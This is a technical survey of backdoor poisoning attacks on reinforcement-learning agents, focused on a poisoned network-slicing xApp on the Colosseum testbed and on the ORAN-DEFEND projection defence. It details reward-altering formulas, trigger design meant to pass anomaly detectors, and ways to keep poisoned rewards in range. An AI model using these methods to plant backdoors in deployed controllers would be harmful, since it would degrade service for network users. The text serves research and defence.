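An attacker can backdoor an image classifier by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels. A reinforcement learning agent has no labels, so the attacker changes rewards instead. The agent values an action by its immediate and later rewards, so the altered reward has to outweigh any bad consequences of the target action. It also affects the values of earlier states, which can spoil the agent's normal behaviour. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) points out that online learning makes poisoning harder still, because the agent produces its own training data and poisoning one step can change what it experiences afterwards.

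The earlier PRB example avoided these problems by setting the discount factor to 0. Suppose it is now 0.9. Under high demand, 30 PRBs keep the queue short and lead to a state worth 5, while 3 PRBs leave a backlog and lead to a state worth 2. With the true rewards of 1.0 and 0.1, the two actions are worth

$$1.0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.9.$$

The attacker has to reverse a gap of 3.6, and 2.7 of that comes from later rewards.

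TrojDRL, a method by Kiourti and colleagues, uses fixed rewards. At selected training steps, the attacker inserts the trigger and sets the reward to 1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does not. In the example, allocating 3 PRBs is then worth 2.8 and allocating 30 is worth 3.5, so the agent still gives the slice 30 PRBs and the backdoor fails.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the backdoor attack on six Atari games. They poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and the agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, where the player has to keep a ball in play, a backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive triggered states, while a clean agent lasted 723 states with the same trigger. Without the trigger, both agents lasted more than 600 states.

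In that version of the attack, the attacker could also override the agent's actions during training to ensure it tried the target action. An attacker who could alter only observations and rewards did almost as well, and the agent lost a life after 26 triggered states. But Breakout may be an easy case, because a single move often has little effect on what happens later. The gap in later rewards is then small, so a fixed reward can outweigh it.

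In the PRB example, a fixed reward of more than 1.35 in each direction would be enough. But Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that no fixed reward size works for every task. In one of their two counterexamples, if the discount factor is above 0.5, another action earns more than the fixed reward, however large it is. In the other, the fixed reward leads the agent to take a longer route where it can collect extra reward, so it no longer performs its normal task well.

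### Cancelling the later rewards

SleeperNets, their alternative, adjusts the reward to suit each situation. If the attacker inserts the trigger at step $t$, the rewards at that step and the one before it become

$$r'_t = \mathbf{1}[a_t = a^+] - \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad r'_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \gamma\left[V(s_t) - V(\tau(s_t))\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a_t = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ cancels whatever follows.

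In the example, the reward for 3 PRBs becomes $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, and the reward for 30 PRBs becomes $0 - 0.9 \times 5 = -4.5$. Once the agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 3 PRBs are worth 1 and 30 PRBs are worth 0. The agent therefore learns to choose 3 PRBs, even though the reward is negative.

The second formula protects normal behaviour. Suppose the step before the trigger earned a reward of 0.5 and led to a state worth 5.5 without the trigger but only 1 with it. The agent might learn to avoid the action that led there. To prevent this, the attacker adds $0.9 \times (5.5 - 1) = 4.05$ to the earlier reward, which becomes 4.55. The total is then $4.55 + 0.9 \times 1 = 5.45$, the same as without the attack.

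Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove that, under these rewards, a policy is optimal in triggered states only if it always takes the target action. In ordinary states, a policy is optimal in the poisoned task exactly when it is optimal in the clean one. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, that each corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows how much reward the current policy would collect from every state. A trigger that overwrites a KPI breaks the second assumption, because two states that differed only in that KPI become identical. The researchers found that breaking this assumption made little difference in practice.

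The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, which a neural network may not reach with limited training. The attacker also does not know the true values, so it estimates them from later rewards in the completed episode. Making these estimates requires outer-loop access to the computer that trains the agent.

SleeperNets reached a success rate of 100% on all six simulated tasks tested, which included driving, robot navigation and stock trading. Without the trigger, the agents' average return was at least 96.5% of a clean agent's. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the return varied considerably on some tasks. For robot navigation, which had the 96.5% figure, the standard deviation was 25 percentage points.

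The advantage over TrojDRL was largest where individual actions had serious consequences. When the attacker could not override actions, TrojDRL reached 99.8% on Breakout but only 57.2% on Highway Merge, a task in which a car joins a motorway.

### Choosing which steps to poison

A backdoor with a high success rate may still do little harm. In the PRB example, 3 PRBs are the right choice under low demand, so a trigger that appears then does not harm the slice. BadRL, the method of Cui and colleagues, estimates how much value the agent would lose by taking the target action in each state and poisons only the states with the largest losses. The attacker uses the same estimates at run time to decide when to insert the trigger, which in the example would be when demand is high.

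BadRL also tailors the trigger to each state, so learning the backdoor interferes less with learning the main task. Cui and colleagues report success rates of almost 100% after poisoning 0.003% of training steps, about an eighth of the share that TrojDRL poisons.

The attacker needs a simulator of the clean task to make these estimates, and access to the training observations and rewards. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea consider this unrealistic when the victim trains in a private environment. A vendor that trains an xApp would have such a simulator anyway. An outsider might build one from public network datasets, but the estimates would be less reliable if the victim's network behaved differently.

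On Breakout, Cui and colleagues report a success rate three times as high as TrojDRL's, which implies that TrojDRL reached at most about 33%. But Kiourti and colleagues measured at least 99% for TrojDRL, and Rathbun, Amato and Oprea measured 99.8%. The groups may have implemented the attack or counted successes differently. With a gap this large, success rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

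### Keeping rewards within their normal range

In the PRB example, true rewards lie between 0.1 and 1.0, but SleeperNets produces rewards of −4.5 and 4.55, which an operator could detect with a simple range check. Many training programs also automatically limit rewards to a fixed range, which would remove most of the attacker's changes.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier attacks put rewards from −5 to 6 into training data for the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. Their method, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within the normal range by changing the record of what the agent did. The attacker looks for steps where the agent took a good action, inserts the trigger into the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent then learns from a false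 record in which the target action led to a good outcome.

In the example, the agent gives the slice 30 PRBs, and the attacker alters the record of that step to show 3 PRBs with the marker present. The reward of 1.0 and the next state's value of 5 are genuine, but the agent attributes them to the wrong action. The table compares the total value of each action in the triggered state under each attack.

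| Attack | 3 PRBs (target) | 30 PRBs | Agent learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 5.5 | 30 PRBs |
| Fixed reward of 1 or −1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 30 PRBs |
| SleeperNets | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3 PRBs |
| Largest reward change within the normal range | 2.8 | 4.6 | 30 PRBs |
| Q-Incept | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3 PRBs |

Q-Incept has guarantees similar to those of SleeperNets, under similar assumptions about the trigger. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows the best action in every state. In practice, the attacker estimates the best action with a separate Q-network trained on the agent's experience.

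The researchers tested Q-Incept on seven tasks and kept the rewards in all the attacks within the normal range. With the larger of two poisoning budgets, Q-Incept's success rate was 100% on five tasks, 93% on a computer network defence task and 62% on Highway Merge. TrojDRL and SleeperNets stayed below 6% on the last two. Without the false actions, Q-Incept's success rate on the network defence task fell below 5%, so the false actions account for most of its effect there.

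Q-Incept's stealth was less consistent. In Pacman, agents it poisoned scored 12% to 22% less in normal play than agents poisoned by SleeperNets. An operator with a clean agent for comparison might notice a loss of that size.

Q-Incept requires access to stored observations, actions and rewards, which a vendor or a dataset contributor could have. But the falsified record might be inconsistent. In a slicing dataset, the stored action could be 3 PRBs while the next KPI report still shows that the slice received 30. An operator could detect such mismatches unless the attacker had also changed those KPIs.

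Another possible check is whether the agent's value estimates are consistent with its rewards. In a well-trained agent, the value of an action should be close to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. False rewards can disturb this relationship. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes SpecDRL, a 2026 method that changes rewards while keeping the mismatch within a set limit. It also poisons the most influential steps and places the trigger where a change to the input is least noticeable. The paper reports a success rate of nearly 100% on 12 Atari games. A range check on rewards could still be useful, because keeping the values consistent does not guarantee that every reward stays within its normal range.

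### Attacks through software libraries and finished models

All of these methods require access to the victim's training process or data, but *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that do not.

TrojanentRL hides the attack in a software library. Many training programs use a ready-made component called a rollout buffer to store the agent's recent steps until the next update. A malicious version of this buffer alters observations and rewards as they pass through. A vendor that installed it would unknowingly produce backdoored xApps.

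Vyas and colleagues describe this as an attack with reduced access because the attacker never touches the vendor's own code. But once training starts, the malicious buffer can change much the same data as TrojDRL can. The attack is easier mainly because the vendor itself installs the buffer.

Vyas and colleagues argue that TrojanentRL's backdoor would survive any defence that retrains the policy with the same malicious buffer, even if the retraining is complete, but they did not test this. An operator that retrained a suspicious xApp with the vendor's own tools could therefore plant the backdoor again, while retraining with a clean library should remove it. In tests on six Atari games, TrojanentRL's success rate was at least 96.7% on three and 23% to 31% on the others.

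InfrectroRL changes the weights of a trained policy and needs no training data. The attacker alters one neuron in each layer so that the first responds only to the trigger and the others pass its signal on until it overrides the policy's normal choice. The extra unit in the earlier robustness example worked on the same principle, staying at zero until one KPI rose above 0.8.

On ordinary inputs, the switch stays off and the policy behaves as if those neurons were missing. The loss in performance depends on how important they were. Agents backdoored with InfrectroRL took the target action at least 99% of the time on all six games when the trigger was present. Their normal performance was unaffected on three games, but fell to about 85% of a clean agent's on Q\*bert and 87% on Seaquest. A slicing policy with a few KPIs as input may have a much smaller network than a policy that plays games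 from images, so losing one neuron per layer could reduce its performance more.

Vyas and colleagues also tested InfrectroRL against SHINE and BIRD, two defences that try to identify the trigger and retrain the policy. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, agents backdoored with TrojDRL scored at least 20 on average after either defence, even with the trigger present, while agents backdoored with InfrectroRL scored about −20. The researchers conclude that InfrectroRL evaded both defences completely on the three games they tested. In Space Invaders, however, at least one episode after BIRD reached a normal score of 620, although the average was 264.

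An attacker using InfrectroRL needs the finished model and a way to deliver the altered version. A vendor has both. An outsider could upload an altered copy of a public model under a similar name, and an honest vendor might then build an xApp on that copy.

### Results across many tasks and training methods

Most of these success rates come from researchers testing their own attacks, often with a trigger designed to work well. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when to insert the trigger, which inputs carry it and what values they take. Its success rates with PPO reached 99.9% on Acrobot, a simulated swinging arm, and 98.3% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An attacker on a real network may not be able to use the best inputs. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes this point about physical robots, where attackers can change only some sensor readings. A compromised phone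 can likewise change only the KPIs it reports.

*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the attacks. It describes 14,664 experiments with TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and a newer attack, UNIDOOR, covering nine control tasks and 47 backdoors. In the experiments where the attacker planted the backdoor by further training an already trained agent, the average success rate on robotic tasks, including Hopper, was only 17.8%.

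These robots choose from a continuous range of movements, whereas the slicing xApp of Lacava and colleagues picks one of 21 allocations. Atari agents also choose from a fixed list of actions, so the average for robots may understate the risk to slicing agents.

The study mainly tested common training aids that help a neural network keep learning as its data changes. These aids had little effect on the attack's success rate when the attacker poisoned an agent from the start of training, but they had more effect when the agent was already trained. Weight clipping, which limits the size of each weight, lowered the success rate by an average of 17%. Ma and colleagues found that a backdoor tends to depend on a few unusually large weights, which clipping reduces. However, clipping also lowered the agents' normal performance by 20%, which is a serious drawback for a defence.

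One aid, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), made backdoors stronger. It steers training toward weights that can change slightly without much effect on the training loss, which seems to make the backdoor more stable. On robotic tasks, SAM raised the backdoor's average success rate from 17.8% to 32.6% and improved normal performance. Combining several aids raised the success rate to as much as 41.8%. Most aids weaken the backdoor, but this may not matter much because an attacker who retrains a finished agent could choose the ones that help.

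Backdoor training also made the loss much more sensitive to small changes in the weights at some points during training. The range of this sensitivity was more than seven times as wide as in clean training, and Ma and colleagues suggest using it to detect backdoors. A vendor could monitor this sensitivity while training an xApp, but an operator that receives only the finished policy would have no training record to examine.

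## A poisoned slicing xApp on the Colosseum testbed

Lacava and colleagues trained a backdoor into a slicing xApp and activated it on a live test network, where it cut a broadband user's throughput by 87%. The SleeperNets attack produced a reliable backdoor only at poisoning budgets of 1% and 10%, and TrojDRL did not produce one at any budget. The researchers designed one of their two triggers to be hard to notice, but did not run a detector or compare the poisoned agent with a clean one.

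### The recordings and the agent

The researchers built MalO-RAN, an open-source framework for poisoning an xApp's training and then running the xApp on a RIC. They trained their agents on the public Col-O-RAN dataset. Polese, Bonati and colleagues describe in *ColO-RAN* how they recorded the dataset on Colosseum, a network emulator with 256 software-defined radios. Half of the radios can act as base stations and phones, and the other half belong to a channel emulator, which distorts the signals as real surroundings would.

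The emulated area was central Rome, with seven base stations at the locations of real ones. They served 42 users, two per slice at each base station, and each base station had 50 PRBs to divide. The recordings cover more than 73 hours and many allocations. After removing malformed entries, Lacava and colleagues had about 35.5 million KPI records, which the base stations had collected for each user and aggregated every 250 ms.

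An agent that learns from recordings cannot observe how its own choices would have affected the network. Polese and colleagues get around this by randomly picking a recorded moment when the network was in the same state and used the allocation that the agent selects. The agent can therefore learn only about recorded allocations. The dataset contains 21, so the agent of Lacava and colleagues has 21 actions.

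That agent is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained with PPO. Its reward is the sum of the shares of requested PRBs that the three slices receive, so it equals 3 when every slice gets all the PRBs it requested.

The xApps that Polese and colleagues built use an autoencoder to compress ten measurements of three KPIs into three numbers before they reach the agent, partly to reduce the effect of outliers. Lacava and colleagues removed the autoencoder so that they could see directly how altered KPIs affect the agent. This may also have made the attack easier, because an autoencoder that dampens outliers could dampen a trigger too.

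The attacker's target action gives the broadband slice 3 PRBs, the smallest allocation in the recordings. Broadband users have the highest demand, so they lose the most. The assumed attacker wants to harm a competitor's customers.

### Two triggers

The researchers chose the triggers after calculating the range of each KPI and the correlations between KPIs.

| Trigger | KPI | Values in the clean recordings | Trigger value |
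|---|---|---|---|
| In range | Connected users | 1 to 20, except 19 | 19 |
| In range | Power headroom | 0 or 31 | 15 |
| Out of range | Downlink buffer (bytes) | 0 to 184,665 | −1 |
| Out of range | Downlink throughput (Mbps) | 0 to 13.88 | −2 |
| Out of range | Downlink packets sent | 0 to 571 | −3 |

Power headroom is how much more power a phone could use to transmit. It correlates weakly with the number of users, and the researchers expected both KPIs to have little influence on a clean policy. They also hoped that values within the normal range would get past an anomaly detector. The KPIs in the out-of-range trigger correlate strongly with each other and affect the reward more. Their trigger values are impossible, so the researchers expected a detector to catch them immediately. The researchers compared the two triggers to find out whether an attacker benefits from knowing how mobile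 networks behave.

The agent normalises its inputs, which makes parts of both triggers almost indistinguishable from normal values. Relative to each KPI's range, −1 byte is practically the same as an empty buffer, and −3 packets is only 0.5% below zero. A throughput of −2 Mbps is 14% below zero, so the agent probably detects this trigger mainly from the throughput. In the other trigger, 19 users is very close to 18 or 20, but a power headroom of 15 is about halfway between the only two values in the clean data. The agent could probably recognise that trigger from the power headroom alone.

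### Success rates

Lacava and colleagues tried four poisoning budgets and three sizes of reward change (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5). The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the three sizes.

| Budget | SleeperNets, in range | SleeperNets, out of range | TrojDRL, in range | TrojDRL, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
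| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

An agent that picked one of the 21 allocations at random would take the target action 4.8% of the time. In every failed attack, the agent took it less often than that. It had apparently learned that 3 PRBs is a bad choice for the broadband slice, and it kept avoiding that choice when the trigger was present.

SleeperNets needed a larger budget for the slicing agent than it did elsewhere. On Highway Merge, the motorway task, Rathbun and colleagues reached a success rate above 95% with a budget of 0.25%. For the slicing agent, doubling the budget from 0.5% to 1% raised the success rate from 3% to about 90%. PPO may contribute to this sharp threshold because, as Polese and colleagues explain, it discards its stored experience after each update. A falsified step therefore influences only one round of learning, and a small budget may leave too few of them in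 each round.

The threshold matters mainly to an attacker who contributes poisoned recordings but cannot test the result, because a budget that is too high fails as badly as one that is too low.

The two triggers worked equally well, and Lacava and colleagues conclude that the attack does not depend on how much the attacker knows about the network. But neither trigger occurs in the clean data, so both satisfy the SleeperNets proof's assumption that normal operation never produces a triggered state. In training, the agent saw these patterns only with rewards set by the attacker. Knowledge of the network might matter more for a trigger made of ordinary values, which the study did not test.

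### Why the largest budget failed

The researchers offer two explanations for the collapse at 25% but tested neither. One is that the agent learned to ignore the altered KPIs because so many of their values no longer matched the rewards. This seems unlikely on its own, because the falsified rewards consistently favour the target action, and more examples of a consistent pattern normally make it easier to learn.

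Their other explanation is that heavy poisoning early in training made the agent always choose 3 PRBs, with or without the trigger. The attack would then have stopped because the agent was already taking the target action, leaving too few poisoned examples for it to learn the trigger. SleeperNets can stop this way, since Rathbun and colleagues poisoned their agents only while the success rate was below 100%.

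However, an agent that always chose 3 PRBs would also choose it on triggered inputs, so the measured success rate would be close to 100%, not 1%. If the agent later stopped choosing 3 PRBs, the success rate would fall and the attack should start again. The explanation could still be correct if training ended before the renewed poisoning took effect. The researchers do not report how often the agents trained at 25% chose 3 PRBs on clean inputs, which would help settle the question.

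The proof by Rathbun and colleagues covers every budget below 100%, so the cause is probably how the agent was trained or how the attack was implemented. One possibility, also untested, is that the falsified rewards interfered with each other. When SleeperNets inserts the trigger at a step, it also changes the previous step's reward. That previous step contains the trigger too about 1% of the time at a budget of 1%, and a quarter of the time at 25%. When it does, the published algorithm changes the same reward twice, and the result depends on which step it processes first.

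### Why TrojDRL failed

Lacava and colleagues attribute TrojDRL's failure to its fixed rewards, which cannot adapt to different states. They suggest that offline training and the large number of actions also made the attack harder. They did not test these explanations separately, for instance by training an agent with fewer actions.

It is surprising that TrojDRL fails so completely, because its average success rate exceeded 85% on four of the six tasks of Rathbun and colleagues. Uddin and colleagues later planted a working TrojDRL backdoor in an agent trained on Colosseum recordings. Their agent had only two actions, which fits the idea that 21 actions make the attack harder. But they also inserted the trigger in half of all training episodes, and this much heavier poisoning could explain the difference too.

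The fixed rewards may have been too small, as in the earlier PRB example. At the largest setting, the agent received 0.5 for the target action and −0.5 for any other. This difference of 1.0 is small compared with the reward of up to 3 that the agent can receive in each later step when the network is well served. TrojDRL's success rate stayed near zero at all three reward sizes, but the researchers did not try a larger one.

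SleeperNets uses a weight between 0 and 1 to control how much of the later reward the attack cancels. With a weight of 0, the agent receives the same kind of fixed reward in triggered states as under TrojDRL, although SleeperNets still corrects the previous step's reward. Comparing success rates across weights could therefore show whether fixed rewards are the problem. Lacava and colleagues used weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 but do not give a separate success rate for each.

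Rathbun and colleagues did make this comparison on Highway Merge with a budget of 0.5%. With a weight of 0 and a fixed reward of 20, SleeperNets came close to 100%, while TrojDRL reached only 57% with a fixed reward of 40. On that task, at least, fixed rewards in triggered states do not explain the gap between the two attacks, so much of it must come from the correction to the earlier step or from SleeperNets working on completed episodes.

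### One user on a live network

For the live test, Lacava and colleagues installed a poisoned agent as an xApp on a near-real-time RIC in Colosseum. They had trained it using SleeperNets with a 10% budget, a reward change of 0.1 and the in-range trigger. The xApp controlled a base station with one phone. The phone belonged to the broadband slice and downloaded data over TCP, which adjusts its sending rate to the available capacity.

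The agent initially gave the slice about 30 PRBs. The researchers activated the trigger about 21 seconds into the run, and the allocation immediately fell to 3 PRBs. Throughput fell by 87% on average. The allocation occasionally jumped back up, which the researchers attribute to the success rate of about 91%.

These figures are consistent with each other. If the slice received 3 PRBs in 91% of decisions and 30 in the rest, its average allocation would be

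$$0.91 \times 3 + 0.09 \times 30 \approx 5.4 \text{ PRBs},$$

or 82% less than before. TCP takes time to speed up again after a slowdown, so the phone probably could not make full use of the short peaks. That may be why throughput fell slightly more than the average allocation.

The data waiting in the base station's buffer also fell, by about 50%, because TCP sent less once the connection slowed. An operator who watched for growing backlogs would therefore have missed this attack, since lower throughput and a shorter queue could equally mean the user wanted less data. The share of requested PRBs that the slice receives should be a better warning sign. The agent's reward already uses this figure, so an operator could keep calculating it after deployment.

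The 87% loss of network performance that the researchers report is a drop in one user's throughput. The other two slices had no users, so the run does not show whether users on those slices would have gained from the attack or how the agent would behave in a busy cell. The researchers also do not say whether they inserted the trigger over E2 or inside the RIC.

Nor do they report how quickly the download recovered once the trigger was gone.

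### How visible the triggers are

The in-range trigger would pass a detector that only checks whether each KPI lies between its lowest and highest recorded values. But a detector that accepts only values found in the clean data would reject both parts of the trigger, since the recordings contain neither 19 users nor a power headroom of 15. The out-of-range trigger is even easier to block, with a rule that rejects negative values. Its success suggests that the agent had no such protection. Lacava and colleagues present these tests as a way to judge whether O-RAN agents need to validate their inputs.

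In the live run, the trigger reported 19 users at a base station that was serving one, which suggests another way to detect it. Base stations in this system report KPIs separately for each user, so a monitor could compare the stated number of users with the number in the reports. An attacker could avoid the mismatch by inventing reports for the other 18 users, but would then have to falsify far more data.

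A list of known values would be less useful on a commercial network, where phones probably report many levels of power headroom and a busy cell could well have 19 users. The trigger would be harder to detect, but it could also appear by accident and reveal the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues expect attacks to work even if triggered states sometimes occur naturally, provided they are rare enough during training.

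An attacker could also build a trigger from values that are common individually but rare together, such as many users and an empty buffer. Checking each KPI separately would not detect this trigger, but checking combinations might. The trigger would probably also be harder for the agent to learn, because many clean records would contain part of it.

The in-range trigger is easier to recognise in the training data than at run time. At a poisoning budget of 10%, one training observation in ten would show 19 users and a power headroom of 15, a combination absent from the public dataset. Lacava and colleagues chose in-range values partly because buyers might otherwise reject the dataset. That concern applies to someone who contributes data, but the attacker they tested controls the training and need not show the data to anyone.

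The falsified rewards could also fail a simple range check. For one group of results, Lacava and colleagues give an average reward change of about 15. If that is the change per altered step, it is five times the highest reward a fully satisfied network can earn. Reward limits defeated earlier attacks on some tasks in the Q-Incept study by Rathbun and colleagues. An honest trainer working with outside data could enforce such limits, but a malicious vendor would leave them out.

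### What the backdoor costs in normal operation

Lacava and colleagues do not report a clean agent for comparison, so their results do not show how much performance the backdoor costs.

They do plot the total reward that the poisoned agents earned per episode, but they explain that SleeperNets' changes to the rewards contribute significantly to that total. A high total therefore does not show that the agent serves its users well.

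In the first 21 seconds of the live run, the agent gave the broadband slice a substantial allocation of about 30 PRBs, which is some evidence that it was behaving normally. A clean agent might have given the phone more, however, because the other slices had no users and the recordings include allocations of up to 42 PRBs for a slice.

The researchers stopped training after 150,000 episodes and acknowledge that the agent may not have learned the best possible policy. An operator might reject a weak agent during validation, before it reached a live network, even without suspecting a backdoor. A vendor could train the agent for longer, but the study does not show whether the backdoor would then remain as effective.

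## Removing triggers from live telemetry: ORAN-DEFEND

An operator that buys a poisoned xApp may be unable to retrain it, but can still control the policy's inputs. Uddin and colleagues propose ORAN-DEFEND, which rewrites every KPI report before it reaches the policy and removes whatever normal traffic would not produce. In their tests, it stopped every attack whose trigger lay in the part of the report that the method removes, but only one of the four attacks whose triggers resembled ordinary KPI patterns.

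### Keeping only the directions that clean data use

KPIs tend to move together. When demand rises, buffer occupancy, throughput and the number of packets sent rise too. So clean reports vary in only a few independent ways, even though each may contain many numbers.

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a defence for a user who has downloaded a policy and cannot retrain it. The user first runs the policy in an environment known to be free of triggers and records the states. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the directions in which those states vary most. The user keeps the top $d$ directions, which form the "safe subspace".

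Let $\mu$ be the average clean state and $U$ the matrix whose columns are the $d$ directions. The defence replaces each observation $s$ with its projection $\hat{s}$:

$$\hat{s} = \mu + UU^\top(s-\mu), \qquad \rho = \|s-\hat{s}\|_2.$$

The policy receives $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$. The residual $\rho$ measures how much the projection removed, and ORAN-DEFEND raises an alarm when $\rho$ exceeds a threshold.

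Suppose an agent reads two KPIs, buffer occupancy and requested PRBs, each rescaled to have an average of 0. In clean data they always rise and fall together along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and no observation is more than 2 units from the average. The true state is $(1.6, 1.2)$, which means high demand. The table shows what happens to three triggers.

| Trigger added | Observation with trigger | After projection | Residual |
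|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 1.2) | (1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| (−1.2, 1.6) | (0.4, 2.8) | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.0 |
| (2.0, 0) | (3.6, 1.2) | (2.88, 2.16) | 1.2 |
| (2.4, 1.8) | (4.0, 3.0) | (4.0, 3.0) | 0 |

The trigger (−1.2, 1.6) is perpendicular to the clean data, so the projection removes it completely, and it can be detected from the large residual. The trigger (2.4, 1.8) points along the clean data, so it passes through unchanged and leaves no residual. A simple range check would still catch it because the result is 5 units from the average.

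The trigger (2.0, 0) changes only the buffer reading. The projection removes the 36% of the trigger's squared length, or "energy", that lies outside the safe subspace. The other 64% still reaches the policy, leaving a trigger 80% as long as the original.

### What the guarantee requires

Bharti and colleagues prove that the sanitized policy performs nearly as well as the best policy, even under attack, if several conditions hold. Clean states must rarely take extreme values. The policy must respond smoothly, so that its action probabilities change by at most $L$ times the change in its input. The attacker can add triggers only outside the safe subspace, and the triggered states must have a bounded average size. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is then highly probable that

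$$V^* - V_{\text{sanitized}} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean states along direction $i$.

The square-root term accounts for the genuine information lost in the projection, which more data cannot reduce. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating the directions from a limited sample, and halving it takes four times as many clean states. The formula has no term for the trigger because the conditions ensure that the projection removes it.

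The bound is very loose for agents that plan far ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only when $L$ times the square root is below 0.01.

In practice the method needed far fewer clean samples than the theory requires. Bharti and colleagues tested it on two Atari games. In a version of Boxing where the agent reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, the trigger was a byte that is always zero in normal play, and 24 clean samples were enough to restore normal performance. In Breakout, where the agent reads images, the trigger was a small square in a corner, and the defence needed tens of thousands of samples. Both triggers used inputs that are empty in normal play, like the marker KPI in the earlier example.

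In both games, the policy lost information it needed when $d$, the number of directions, was too small, and part of the trigger got through when $d$ was too large.

### Results when the trigger lies outside the safe subspace

Uddin and colleagues applied this method to the Colosseum recordings that Lacava and colleagues also used. Each observation covers eight KPIs over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The victim is a DQN with two actions, one good and one harmful. The researchers planted backdoors in it with TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept, the four methods described earlier. They estimated the safe subspace from 2,048 clean observations, kept 20 directions, and ran 80 episodes of 50 steps for each condition.

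The main test confined the triggers to the unused directions in training and at run time. The attacks lowered the agent's average return from about 0.17 to about −4.7. Projection recovered 100% of that loss for all four methods and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions.

These four successes are nearly one result, because the projection removes any trigger confined to the unused directions. The policy then receives the same input as it would without an attack, regardless of how the attacker planted the backdoor. The test does show that the agent can still choose actions well using 20 directions instead of 160, which the operator would want to know before using the filter on ordinary traffic.

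The proof does not strictly cover this agent. A DQN normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the input can switch it from one action to the other, and no finite $L$ describes such a policy.

The fall in return is also a poor measure of the harm to users. Uddin and colleagues subtract a penalty for each harmful action, and they varied its size in a separate test. The return under attack was −0.16 with no penalty and −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12. More than nine-tenths of the loss therefore comes from the penalty, so "return recovery" is mostly another count of harmful actions.

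Two other results make it unclear how much the agent uses its KPIs. Recovery stayed at 100% when the researchers estimated the subspace from only eight clean samples, which can span at most eight directions. It also stayed at 100% when 10% of the calibration data contained triggers, although the resulting subspace was on average about 79° from the clean one. If the agent can choose well after a filter has replaced most of its information, a cruder filter might have scored as well. A useful control would be to feed the agent the average clean observation at every step and measure how often it still picks the good action.

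Uddin and colleagues measure the alarm by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered observation has a larger residual than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The alarm scored between 0.98 and 1.00.

The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, so an operator cannot predict it from the AUROC alone. Even at the slowest pace of a near-real-time RIC, one decision per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 36 false alarms per hour. The projection can protect the agent without the alarm, as long as the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

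### Triggers that resemble ordinary traffic

The researchers then let the triggers alter the KPI patterns the agent normally relies on. The table shows how much of each trigger's energy lay outside the safe subspace, the share of its length that remains after projection (calculated from the energy), and how much of the lost return each of two defences recovered. Uddin and colleagues tested the autoencoder as an alternative to projection.

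| Backdoor | Energy outside | Length that survives | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 57% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 74% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 80% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection removed two-thirds of the SleeperNets trigger's energy but recovered less than a quarter of the loss. This is less surprising given that more than half of the trigger's length remained and the policy had learned to respond strongly to it. The TrojDRL trigger has the same energy split as the trigger (2.0, 0) in the two-KPI example.

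The names in the table can mislead because the attacks differ here in the shape of their triggers. An attacker using BadRL could choose a trigger shaped like TrojDRL's, and projection would then probably fail against it too. The BadRL attack was also the weakest, lowering the return only to −2.21, which suggests that the agent took the harmful action in about half of the steps. Uddin and colleagues call the energy fraction the sole predictor of recovery, but they base this on four cases in which the poisoning method, trigger shape and attack strength all changed together.

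The recovery figure for SleeperNets is also uncertain. Two of the paper's tables give 22.1%, while a third gives 7.5% for what appears to be the same test. By either figure, most of the damage remained.

The alarm failed along with the projection. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.62 for SleeperNets, Q-Incept and TrojDRL. With TrojDRL, triggered observations often had smaller residuals than clean ones. This can happen if a trigger overwrites a noisy KPI with a smoother pattern, which removes some of the normal noise from the residual.

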